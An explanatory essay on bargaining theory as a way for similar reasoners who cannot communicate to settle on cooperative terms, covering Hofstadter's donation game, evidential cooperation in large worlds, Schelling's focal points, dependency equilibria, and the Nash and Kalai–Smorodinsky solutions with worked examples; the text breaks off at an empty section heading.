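# Bargaining solutions as focal points for agents who reason alike

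## What must agents settle if they reason alike but cannot talk?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Its central concept is the bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome for every such situation. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950, and economists usually apply such rules to people who negotiate. Work by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein suggests another use. Agents who reason alike may each have grounds to cooperate without communicating, but they still have to choose the same terms. They might all converge on a bargaining solution that follows from a few simple axioms.

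### The donation game

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the case for cooperating without communication with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting one another. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Everyone cares only about their own bank balance. If all twenty send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all send D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

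D is the right answer on the standard analysis. If k of the others send C, a player gets 2k dollars by cooperating and 2k + 5 by defecting. Defecting pays $5 more whatever k is, and nothing the player writes can change k. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, under which an agent ranks actions by their effects.

Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprinted his June 1983 magazine column attacking this reasoning. He had written to twenty friends with a slightly different game, which paid each of them $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The only possible outcomes are then that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone earns more if all cooperate. Hofstadter called thinkers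 who reason this way and count on one another to do so "superrational", though most of his friends defected.

Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on similarity, since nobody outside a thought experiment guarantees that the players are perfectly rational. If the others think much as I do, my choice is evidence about theirs. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account, because it ranks actions by what an agent should expect given that it takes them. The players need not be copies of one another. Sending C costs $5, so it is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, which is about 13 percentage points in the probability that each of the nineteen others cooperates.

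A defender of causal decision theory will answer that the other replies are already in their envelopes. Hofstadter agrees that a player who switches from D to C changes only her picture of what the envelopes contain, but he says that if she trusts her own logic, she must suppose it led the others to the same choice. Philosophers still disagree. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the other answer.

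The argument also requires that players know little about what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction who tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice then gives almost no further evidence about the others, so the reason to send C is gone. He thinks people on Earth are mostly in this position, because they have plenty of other evidence about each other and seldom resemble each other closely enough.

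### When "do the same" names no action

The donation game is easy to solve for those who accept the superrational argument, because every player has the same two options and faces the same payoffs. Few real cases are like that. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) works through a small example, derived from one by Stuart Armstrong, in which the agents want different things and have different means.

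Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Alice's utility is simply the total that the two of them spend on her. Bob's has diminishing returns: x units of utility for him cost x²/2 units of resource, so that an outlay of r yields √(2r). Returns diminish separately on Alice's outlay and on Bob's. If Alice spends a on Bob and Bob spends b on Alice, then

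- Alice's utility is (10 − a) + b;
- Bob's utility is √(2a) + √(2(5 − b)).

When each serves only itself, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. The first unit Alice spends on Bob gives him √2, about 1.41, while the last unit Bob spends on himself gives him only about 0.33. If they swap one unit for one, Alice still gets 10 and Bob gets about 4.24. If Bob gives slightly more than one unit in return, both do better than they would without the swap.

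Alice and Bob could "do the same" by giving equal amounts or by giving equal fractions of what they have. If they give equal amounts, Alice always ends with exactly 10, so she has no reason to take part. If they give equal fractions, she ends up worse off than before because she has twice as much to give. For example, she falls to 7.5 if each gives half. An instruction to "do the same" therefore has to specify what should be the same about the two actions, and Alice and Bob can disagree about that even while reasoning in the same way about whether to cooperate.

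Nor is there a shortage of good terms. The table follows from Treutlein's formulas; he calculates the row with 1.85 and 3.15 himself.

| Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on Alice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

In bargaining theory, the *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities the agents could jointly bring about, including by randomising. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Every row of the table except the top one lies on it. The *disagreement point* gives the utilities the agents get if there is no compromise, and gains are measured from it. Treutlein uses (10, √10) for Alice and Bob, though he notes that it is unclear what should count as the absence of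 a compromise when there are no talks to break down. A *bargaining solution* is a function that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible outcome. Nash's rule, for instance, returns the row with 1.85 and 3.15.

*Utility* numbers represent an agent's preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes, but those preferences determine the numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u describes what Bob wants, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. At (11, 4), Alice's gain of 1 and Bob's gain of 0.84 look nearly equal, but Bob's gain becomes 84 if his utility is measured in hundredths. "Let both gain equally" is therefore no better defined than "do the same" unless the agents already share a scale.

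A mismatch is wasteful even when both agents mean well. Suppose that Alice follows the terms that are best for her and spends 1.25 on Bob, while Bob follows the terms that are best for him and spends 2.5 on Alice. Alice ends with a utility of 11.25 and Bob with 3.82. If each had spent half of the same total on Bob, he would have had 3.87 and Alice would still have had 11.25. The loss is small here, but on smooth frontiers agents always miss some gain they could have shared when they trade off their two utilities at different rates, as Alice and Bob do.

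### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people pick the same option when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he reports puzzles that he tried on informal samples. In one, two players each write down a claim to part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100, and otherwise nothing. Any pair of claims totalling exactly $100 would have worked equally well as an agreement, yet 36 of 40 people wrote $50. Such an option is a *focal point*, which agents choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one.

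Focal points can work even when they favour one player. In another puzzle, players A and B win money if they name the same side of a coin. Heads pays A $3 and B $2, and tails pays A $2 and B $3. Of the 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position, though they would have earned more by matching on tails. Schelling argues that the disadvantaged player gives way because the other expects it, and because a player who holds out for better terms will usually get nothing.

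Schelling's tax puzzle comes closest to Alice and Bob, since the players differ in means. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a tax of $25 between them without talking. Most proposed shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. Proportionality wins by default because no particular graduated scale is obvious enough for both to think of it, even though one could argue that the richer person should pay a still larger share. But when Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. He also denied that such outcomes are especially fair, and said they attract people because they are simple and unique.

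Focal points can depend on a shared history. In Schelling's most famous puzzle, two strangers must choose where to meet in New York without any prior arrangement. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005), he recalled that many students in the 1950s named the information desk at Grand Central Station, where they used to meet their dates off the train. Students he asked later almost never named it. He got the idea for the puzzle on a road trip with two friends, when each of them worked out separately where they should meet if they lost one another in a strange city. They wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out and that public transport reaches. This left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office because they had been collecting their mail at post offices along the way.

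The road trip is the more useful case for agents who share no culture, because the friends narrowed their options mostly with criteria that anyone might think of. Bargaining theorists work similarly when they write down axioms and look for the one rule that satisfies them. But the friends' criteria left three candidates, and they needed a shared habit to choose among them.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, puts the idea in game-theoretic terms. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria. Anything in a game's setting or history that draws attention to one of them can lead the players to expect it, which gives them reason to play it. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Myerson adds that theories of cooperative games can be read as theories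 of which equilibrium is focal, based only on the payoffs. Myerson also reports a doubt of Schelling's that applies to any bargaining solution: every theorist can regard his own rule as self-enforcing once everybody has accepted it.

### Agents who can never meet

Oesterheld and Treutlein have in mind agents much farther apart than two strangers in New York. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Oesterheld first called multiverse-wide superrationality, starts from the hypothesis that the universe is large enough to hold many civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members presumably reason about problems like the donation game much as humans do, but want other things. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can raise its own utility by 1, or raise by 100 the utility of distant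 agents who care about other things as well. Elsewhere, a lover of art whose world is full of both art and suffering faces the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, each can take its own decision to help as evidence that the other helps. No message can spoil this, because none can travel between them. Forethought points out in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) that free-riding is not a problem either, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself gets evidence that the agents correlated with it are keeping theirs. ECL assumes that the agents care about what happens in places they will never observe.

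*Acausal trade* is a broader idea than ECL. LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate. The agents need not be alike, but each must be able to predict the other well enough, perhaps by simulating it, to foresee a plan to defect and defect in response. Treutlein treats ECL as the special case in which similarity takes the place of simulation, and he thinks the general kind is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He sees no sharp line between the two, however, because an agent engaged in ECL has to work out what a similar but not identical reasoner would do while that reasoner tries to do the same. This is part of his case for applying bargaining theory to agents who never bargain.

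His proposal has three steps. First, somebody has to select a compromise. The evidential argument gives Alice and Bob a reason to cooperate, but it rules out only the top row of the table, and any agent that acts in effect chooses one of the remaining rows.

Second, a bargaining solution could be the focal point. Plausible axioms can support it, and agents with very different aims might accept the same axioms. A rule has to be simple for one agent's use of it to be evidence that others use it too. For the same reason, Treutlein prefers rules already in the economics literature to new ones. Other reasoners are more likely to find a rule that economists have already found.

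Third, if humans adopt some simple solution, other agents similar to them will probably adopt it too. Treutlein openly presents this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, unsupported by any equilibrium analysis. He proves that the Nash bargaining outcome can be a dependency equilibrium, which is a shared belief about everyone's actions under which each action is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. But the same proof covers every other outcome that improves on the Nash equilibrium for all agents.

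## Why does reasoning alike not settle the terms?

An agent who expects others to choose as it does holds a belief about everybody's actions at once. In *Dependency Equilibria*, the philosopher Spohn (2007) proposed a test of whether such a belief can be rational. He wanted to show that two people can rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This game has the structure of the donation game but only two players. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

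### A test for shared beliefs

Suppose that Ann and Bob each choose an action. A joint distribution p gives a probability to every pair of actions, and p(b | a) is the probability that Bob plays b given that Ann plays a. Write u(a, b) for Ann's utility. Then p is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every action a that has positive probability and every alternative a′,

Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b),

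where both sums run over Bob's actions, and if the same holds for Bob with the roles reversed. In words, Ann asks of each action what it would lead her to expect of Bob, and nothing she might do looks worse to her than anything else she could do.

If p makes it certain that both cooperate, Ann's defecting has probability zero, so the probability of Bob's cooperating given that she defects is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Spohn therefore approaches p through a sequence of distributions that give every combination of actions a positive probability, and compares the expected utilities in the limit. For example, the r-th distribution could put probability 1 − 1/r on joint cooperation and nearly all of the rest on joint defection. As r grows, Ann's expected utility approaches 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so joint cooperation passes the test. If the sequence instead made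 Bob's action independent of hers, her expected utility from defecting would approach 3. But the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, which makes the test easy to pass.

Two older concepts use a stricter comparison. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced, a device draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only their own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. The three concepts differ in what Ann expects of Bob when she thinks about switching.

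| Equilibrium | Ann's expectation of Bob if she plays a | Her expectation if she switches to a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | his overall probabilities | the same |
| Correlated | his probabilities given a | still those given a |
| Dependency | his probabilities given a | his probabilities given a′ |

In a correlated equilibrium, a device recommends an action to each player. If Ann disobeys, the device's recommendation to Bob stays the same, so the equilibrium leaves out the idea that Bob will probably do as Ann does. Joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, as well as its only Nash equilibrium.

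Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) uses algebraic geometry to study dependency equilibria, and identifies the Nash equilibria among them with the tensors of rank one, which are the joint distributions that factor into a separate distribution for each player. Cooperation with certainty complicates this, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome always factors, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein addresses this by examining the sequence of distributions that approximates the equilibrium. If the players' actions are independent throughout the sequence, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. Agents who see no dependence between their choices therefore have no equilibria available to them beyond the Nash equilibria.

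One objection is that in games of this kind, neither player's action can influence the other's. Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, as though Ann's and Bob's choices each caused the other, but he answers that a correlation may indicate a common cause. A later manuscript, *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, similarly argues that the players need only believe that something influences them both. Agents in ECL have no shared past that could do so. Treutlein appeals instead to the similarity of their decision procedures, which he thinks one could regard as a logical dependency or as a common cause in an abstract sense.

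Spohn also compares dependency equilibria with the "mirror principle", by which people in the same decision situation act in the same way. He accepts what the principle implies for the prisoner's dilemma, but finds it hard to see how to apply it in asymmetric situations. Dependency equilibria do not presuppose symmetry, so they suit cases like Alice and Bob's.

### When the others want something else

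Treutlein applies the concept to a dilemma between agents with different values. There are two types of player, and each player thinks every other player is equally likely to be either type. A cooperator produces 2 units of utility for each player, whatever their type. A defector produces 3 for each player of its own type, itself included, and nothing for the other type.

Suppose first that everybody is certain to act alike, and that a player faces m others. If it cooperates, it gets 2 from itself and 2 from each of them, or 2 + 2m. If it defects, it gets 3 from itself and an average of 1.5 from each of the others, because only half of them are likely to share its type. That makes 3 + 1.5m. Cooperation is better only when m exceeds 2. With a single other player the figures are 4 and 4.5, so even perfect correlation gives no reason to cooperate. With ten others they are 22 and 18. (Treutlein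 describes this larger case as a game of ten players, but his figures fit ten others.)

Correlation with one's own type favours defection, since a player would rather have 3 than 2 from each of its fellows. Only correlation with the other type can favour cooperating. Suppose players of the same type always act alike, and a player of the other type cooperates with probability q if I cooperate and q′ if I defect. Treutlein's formulas then imply that cooperating is better when q − q′ is greater than 1/2 + 1/m. With ten others, q must exceed q′ by more than 60 percentage points, and the threshold never falls below 50 however many players there are. I therefore need strong evidence about the players who want something different from me, while in the donation game a difference of about 13 points was enough.

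### Almost any terms will pass

Each player in that dilemma has only one way to cooperate. When there are many ways to cooperate, nearly all of them pass the test. Spohn proved for two players that a combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well under it as in some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends the result to more players, to players who do not know one another's types, and to continuous choices such as how much to spend. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games.

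To illustrate the proof, take the terms on which Alice spends 2 on Bob and Bob spends 3 on Alice, which give them utilities of 11 and 4. Their only Nash equilibrium is for each to keep everything, which gives them 10 and 3.16. Suppose they believe that they will carry out the terms with probability 1 − 1/r and will otherwise both keep everything. If Alice spends 2, she can infer that Bob spends 3. If she spends any other amount, she has to conclude that Bob is spending nothing on her, so she gets at most 10. Bob reasons in the same way and would get at most 3.16 by departing from the terms. As r grows, they approach certainty that both will carry out the terms, and neither has a reason to depart from them. Alice never spends 1, for example, in either of these cases, so the proof adds a third, much rarer case in which she does so while Bob still keeps everything.

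The same argument works with 1.85 and 3.15 in place of 2 and 3, so the Nash solution is also a dependency equilibrium. So are the best terms for Alice, the best terms for Bob, and even the one-for-one swap, which is not on the Pareto frontier. Treutlein concludes that dependency equilibrium will not help to narrow down what agents in ECL should believe about one another.

The terms stay open even without the strange beliefs in the proof, where Alice would have to take an extra penny of generosity on her part as a sign that Bob gives nothing. Suppose instead that small changes in one agent's action indicate small changes in the other's, as one would expect of similar agents. For example, both might be convinced that Bob spends exactly 1 more than Alice, whatever the level. Alice then gets 11 at any level within their means, and Bob does best when she spends 2 and he spends 3. If both think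 the difference is 1.3, they end up at the Nash solution, and if they think it is zero, they each spend 2.5. Each division on the frontier has its own fixed difference that would support it.

Reasoning alike can even guarantee that agents fail to coordinate. Spohn considers a game in which Ann and Bob want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Each gets 2 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In one dependency equilibrium, both insist on their own favourite with probability 2/3 and both give way with probability 1/3. In either case they go to different concerts, so they never meet. Neither has a reason to change, since each expects to miss the other at either concert.

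The concept also assumes much of what agents in ECL would have to establish, because it requires all players to hold the same belief about how everyone's actions depend on one another. Treutlein calls this too restrictive unless some mechanism, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, could produce this shared belief. The belief "If I use this rule, they will use it too" would suffice, but agents would have to get it from outside the theory of dependency equilibria.

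### One outcome, several ways to reach it

Players who agree on an outcome may still not have settled which actions to take. In an example by Treutlein, each of two players can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1. A player can split the unit equally, for instance, or give itself 2 and the other player −1. The disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). The players reach this solution if each contributes (0.5, 0.5), but also if one contributes (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). If the first player contributes (2, −1) while the second contributes (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5). The second player is then worse off than without any compromise, although both players were aiming for (1, 1).

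Treutlein does not think this matters much. As long as the contributions simply add up, a mismatch of this kind stays on the Pareto frontier and only shifts utility from one player to the other. The problem also disappears if the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary contains no straight segment. If two different pairs of contributions reached the same frontier point, combining the first player's part of one with the second player's part of the other would give another point on the frontier. The straight segment between these two points would also lie on the frontier, which strict convexity rules out. This is why Alice and Bob avoid the problem. Alice's utility is linear in what is spent on her, but Bob's diminishing returns curve the whole frontier, so only 1.85 and 3.15 lead to the Nash solution.

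He adds that trouble could arise only if both players' frontiers have straight stretches of exactly the same slope, which he considers very unlikely in practice, though he has not formalised the point. This seems right for agents with unrelated aims, but it is less convincing when both value a common resource in proportion to its amount, because their slopes then coincide. Treutlein suggests that (0.5, 0.5) could then stand out as the symmetric choice, but "each keeps its own unit" is also symmetric and about as simple.

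### Correlated on what?

Alice's decision to spend 1.85 is not in itself evidence that Bob spends 3.15. He has different means and returns, and 1.85 has no special significance in his situation. Correlation between actions is enough in the donation game, where everyone has the same two options, but Alice and Bob need correlation at a higher level than their actions.

Alice and Bob could be correlated on a rule. If both maximise the product of their gains, they arrive at 1.85 for Alice and 3.15 for Bob, and their actions are different but compatible. Oesterheld has this kind of correlation in mind when he argues that all agents with the same decision algorithm should adopt the same weighted sum of utilities. For a shared rule to work, Alice and Bob must also have much the same picture of the feasible set and the disagreement point.

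But few agents start out with a rule. More plausibly, they share a method for finding one, such as looking for attractive axioms and working out which rule satisfies them. Suppose this search ends at the Nash solution 70% of the time and at a second rule 30% of the time, independently for each agent. If Alice knows these odds, she learns nothing about Bob's result from her own, and their results will match only 58% of the time. Her result is evidence about his only if she is unsure of the odds, or if the two agents are so similar that the same chance events affect both searches. A shared method therefore helps most when it almost always leads to the same rule.

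Treutlein relies on psychological plausibility to draw conclusions about one agent's search from another's, and he lists as an open question whether one can rigorously justify the inference from "I choose the Nash solution" to "others probably do so too". He also leaves open which agents count as similar enough, and how humans, who cannot inspect anyone's source code, could assess the dependence between agents' choices.

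The order of reasoning is also a problem. Under evidential decision theory, Alice should work out what each action indicates about Bob and then choose. But Bob's action depends on what he thinks his own options indicate about her. Treutlein concludes that an agent cannot cleanly separate its beliefs from its choice, because it already has to make choices while working out what to believe. If it commits to responding to others in a certain way, that may change what it should expect of them.

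This reopens the conflict over terms. Alice might resolve to spend only 1.25, hoping that Bob will think about what an agent like her would do and conclude that he should spend 3.75. Bob can likewise resolve to spend 2.5, hoping that Alice will conclude she should do the same. If both do this, they end up with the mismatch from the earlier example, and if either had foreseen the other's resolution, it is unclear who should have given way. Max Daniel commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper that this problem was close to some of his own reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans, and that writing on ECL had neglected it. Treutlein responds that people need some beliefs about other agents even if they cannot solve the problem, and that thinking about a hypothetical negotiation is one way to improve their guesses.

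### Coordinating without correlation

Schelling's players find focal points without treating their own choices as evidence of anything. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, describe this as a meeting of minds over cues that both players recognise. Standard game theory has trouble explaining it. In a game like the concert problem, swapping the players and the options leaves the game unchanged, so a player who only looks for the best reply to the other has no reason to favour either meeting place. Labels can break the tie. If the players are called King and Duke, both may settle on the option that King prefers.

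The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of *team reasoning*, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Suppose two players each say "high" or "low" and get 10 each if both say "high", 1 each if both say "low" and nothing otherwise. A player who asks what she should do wants to match the other player, so she can't decide until she has predicted the other's choice, and the other player has the same problem. A team reasoner sees that the best outcome is for both to say "high", so she says "high". She does not need to think that this makes the other player more likely to say it too.

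In Bacharach's *variable frame theory*, people can choose an option only under descriptions that occur to them. Imagine ten wooden blocks, nine blue and one red, and two players who win a prize if they pick the same one. A player who doesn't notice colour can only "pick a block", which succeeds one time in ten. Noticing colour adds the option "pick the red one". If the other player notices colour and picks red with probability v, and otherwise picks at random, choosing red succeeds with probability v + (1 − v)/10, which is better than one in ten for any positive v. A description is useful for coordination if it singles out one option and is likely to occur to the other player.

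Bargaining solutions are consistent with this account. "Maximise the product of the gains" singles out one point on Alice and Bob's frontier, but it is unclear how likely a distant reasoner is to think of that rule. "Split equally" comes to mind far more easily, but it doesn't pick out a point until Alice and Bob agree on what to measure. This supports Treutlein's preference for rules that economists have already found, without requiring that one agent's search be evidence of another's.

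Neither theory removes the need to choose terms. A team reasoner must know which outcome is best for the team, which is obvious when the choice is between both players getting 10 and both getting 1. Team reasoning rules out Alice and Bob keeping everything, but each would rank the divisions on the frontier differently. They could give the team an aim, such as maximising the product of gains, but they would then disagree about which aim to choose.

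Conflicting interests also seem to weaken focal points. Isoni and colleagues report an experiment by Crawford and colleagues (2008) in which players chose between options labelled X and Y. When any match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players picked at random would have matched 64% of the time. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, $6 or $10, and the players preferred different options, that rate fell to between 38% and 47%. Schelling's informal coin puzzle had suggested that disadvantaged players would give way more readily.

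Ordinary focal points cannot replace correlation for Alice and Bob. Myerson describes focal points as helping players choose among several Nash equilibria, but Alice and Bob have only one. In it, each keeps everything, because each gains by spending less on the other, whatever the other does. The cooperative terms become equilibria only when the two take their own choices as evidence about each other. Alice and Bob could also reach those terms through team reasoning, but only if both think of themselves as members of one team.

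Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points that depend on labels, such as names or precedents, from those that depend on payoffs, such as an equal split or the largest total. Agents in separate universes have no common history, so they share few labels. They can still reason about the feasible set and the disagreement point, which are all that a bargaining solution takes into account.

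## What do the main bargaining solutions choose, and from which axioms?

The theory of bargaining solutions began with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which reduced situations such as wage talks, barter and trade between nations to a feasible set and a disagreement point. Nash assumed that both agents could gain and that the feasible set is convex, which is true if the agents can randomise. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey, mentions that critics object to leaving out everything else about a situation, but all the rules it covers leave it out.

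### Four solutions to one problem

Suppose Carol and Dan can reach any pair of utilities in the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (12, 0), where Carol's utility comes first. If they do not cooperate, both get 0. Dan can get his maximum of 4 as long as Carol gets no more than 4. Beyond that, each extra unit for Carol lowers Dan's maximum by half a unit. The Pareto frontier is therefore the segment of the line y = 6 − x/2 from (4, 4) to (12, 0).

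The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. For Carol and Dan the product is x(6 − x/2) = 6x − x²/2, which is largest at x = 6. Carol then gets 6 and Dan gets 3, for a product of 18, compared with 16 at (4, 4) and 0 at (12, 0). At (6, 3), raising Carol's gain by 1%, or 0.06, lowers Dan's by 0.03, which is also 1%. Anywhere else on the frontier, one of them could gain a larger percentage than the other would lose.

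The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is the most it could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Carol's largest gain is 12 and Dan's is 4, so the rule requires x/12 = y/4, or y = x/3. This line meets the frontier where x/3 = 6 − x/2, at (7.2, 2.4), so each gets 60% of their largest gain. Howard Raiffa described the rule in 1953, and Kalai and Smorodinsky derived it from axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

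The *egalitarian solution* is the best outcome at which both gain equally. Setting x = 6 − x/2 gives (4, 4). The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum of utilities, which on the frontier is 6 + x/2. This sum increases with x, so the solution is (12, 0), where Dan gets nothing.

| Solution | Principle | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | equal gains | 4 | 4 |
| Nash | largest product of gains | 6 | 3 |
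| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of the largest possible gains | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Utilitarian | largest sum | 12 | 0 |

With two agents, the Nash solution always lies on the frontier between the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes, or coincides with one of them. At the Nash solution, a small move along the frontier raises one agent's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If Carol gains more than Dan there, he loses less than one unit for each extra unit she gains. Moving further in her favour would then raise the sum of their gains, and moving back would make their gains more equal.

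### Four shared axioms

Treutlein lists four axioms that he thinks a compromise should satisfy. One of them, *individual rationality*, requires that nobody ends up below the disagreement point. The utilitarian solution violates it because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. If Carol and Dan could each get 1 without cooperating, the utilitarian solution would still be (12, 0), which leaves Dan worse off than if he had refused to cooperate.

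*Pareto optimality* requires an outcome on the Pareto frontier. The egalitarian solution can violate this axiom. It satisfies only a weak form, which forbids outcomes that *everyone* could improve on. If the corners were (0, 0), (0, 4), (12, 4) and (12, 0), Carol could gain more without Dan gaining less. The egalitarian solution would still pick (4, 4), because it requires equal gains, while the other three rules would all pick (12, 4).

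*Scale invariance* requires that the outcome not depend on the zero or unit used to measure an agent's utility. Suppose Dan adopts a unit one third the size, so all his numbers triple. The frontier now runs from (4, 12) to (12, 0), with equal gains at (7.2, 7.2) and the largest sum at (4, 12). Converted back to the old units, the egalitarian outcome moves from (4, 4) to (7.2, 2.4) and the utilitarian outcome from (12, 0) to (4, 4). The Nash solution stays at (6, 3), because tripling Dan's numbers triples every product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also stays the same, because it depends on fractions of each agent's maximum, which have no unit.

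Nash's own barter example illustrates this. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them, and Nash lists each object's utility to each man, noting that the two utility scales are arbitrary. At the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though its listed utility is 2 for him and only 1 for Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product of the gains would fall from 60 to 56. A utilitarian who took the numbers at face value would leave the ball with Bill, but the example gives no basis for comparing Bill's 2 with Jack's 1.

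Scale invariance means that changing the zero or unit of an agent's utility doesn't change the outcome. The outcome still depends on how quickly an agent's returns diminish. Kıbrıs illustrates this with talks between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff and the candidate wants a high one. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give t = 1/2. If the candidate's utility is instead √t, which makes it more averse to risk, the Nash solution gives t = 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives t ≈ 0.38. Under both solutions, an agent does better when the other side is more averse to risk.

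The last shared axiom is *anonymity*, which requires that if the agents swap places, their utilities swap too. All four solutions satisfy it, at least when no two outcomes tie for the largest sum. Nash used a weaker version called symmetry, which requires equal gains only when swapping the agents leaves the feasible set unchanged. He took it to express equal bargaining skill.

Without anonymity, Nash's other axioms also allow the *weighted Nash solutions*, which maximise the product of the gains, each raised to an exponent that represents the agent's bargaining power. With weights p for Carol and 1 − p for Dan, the outcome is (12p, 6(1 − p)) for any p from 1/3 to 1, which covers the entire frontier. A weight of 0.6 for Carol reproduces the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Treutlein finds anonymity plausible but regrets that it takes no account of who contributes what. If Carol supplied nearly all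 the resources behind the feasible set, an anonymous solution would still give her the same gain as if Dan had supplied them.

### Nash's theorem

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy all four axioms when there are two agents, so choosing between them takes a fifth. Nash's fifth axiom was *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which removing unchosen outcomes must not change the choice. He argued that if two people agree on a fair bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to rule out some of the other bargains in advance, as long as the one they consider fair remains available. Kıbrıs prefers the neutral name "contraction independence", because it is controversial whether unchosen outcomes are irrelevant.

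Nash proved that only one rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence. His argument has three steps, which Carol and Dan's problem can illustrate.

The first step is to rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For Carol and Dan, this divides her utilities by 6 and his by 3. The corners become (0, 0), (0, 4/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (2, 0), and the frontier lies on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In general, no feasible outcome can lie beyond that line. If one did, the agents could choose a lottery that gives them (1, 1) with high probability and the other outcome with low probability. Near (1, 1) the product rises whenever the sum does, so the lottery's product would be above 1, which contradicts (1, 1) having the largest product.

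The second step is to enclose the feasible set in a symmetric set that also stops at the line. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is enough here. Nash used a large square with one side along the line, which can also contain outcomes below the disagreement point. In the enclosing set, symmetry requires equal utilities and Pareto optimality requires a point on the line, so the solution must be (1, 1).

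The third step removes everything that was added. Since (1, 1) is still available, it remains the choice by independence. Scale invariance then implies that the choice in the original units is (6, 3). The same steps work for any two-agent problem, so every rule that satisfies the four axioms picks the outcome with the largest product.

According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Alvin Roth showed in 1977 that Nash's axioms still yield his solution if Pareto optimality is replaced with strong individual rationality, the requirement that everyone strictly gains. If the requirement is only that nobody loses, the axioms allow both the Nash solution and the rule that always returns the disagreement point. Agents who accept Nash's other axioms and insist on gaining something therefore reach the Pareto frontier without assuming Pareto optimality.

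### Independence or monotonicity?

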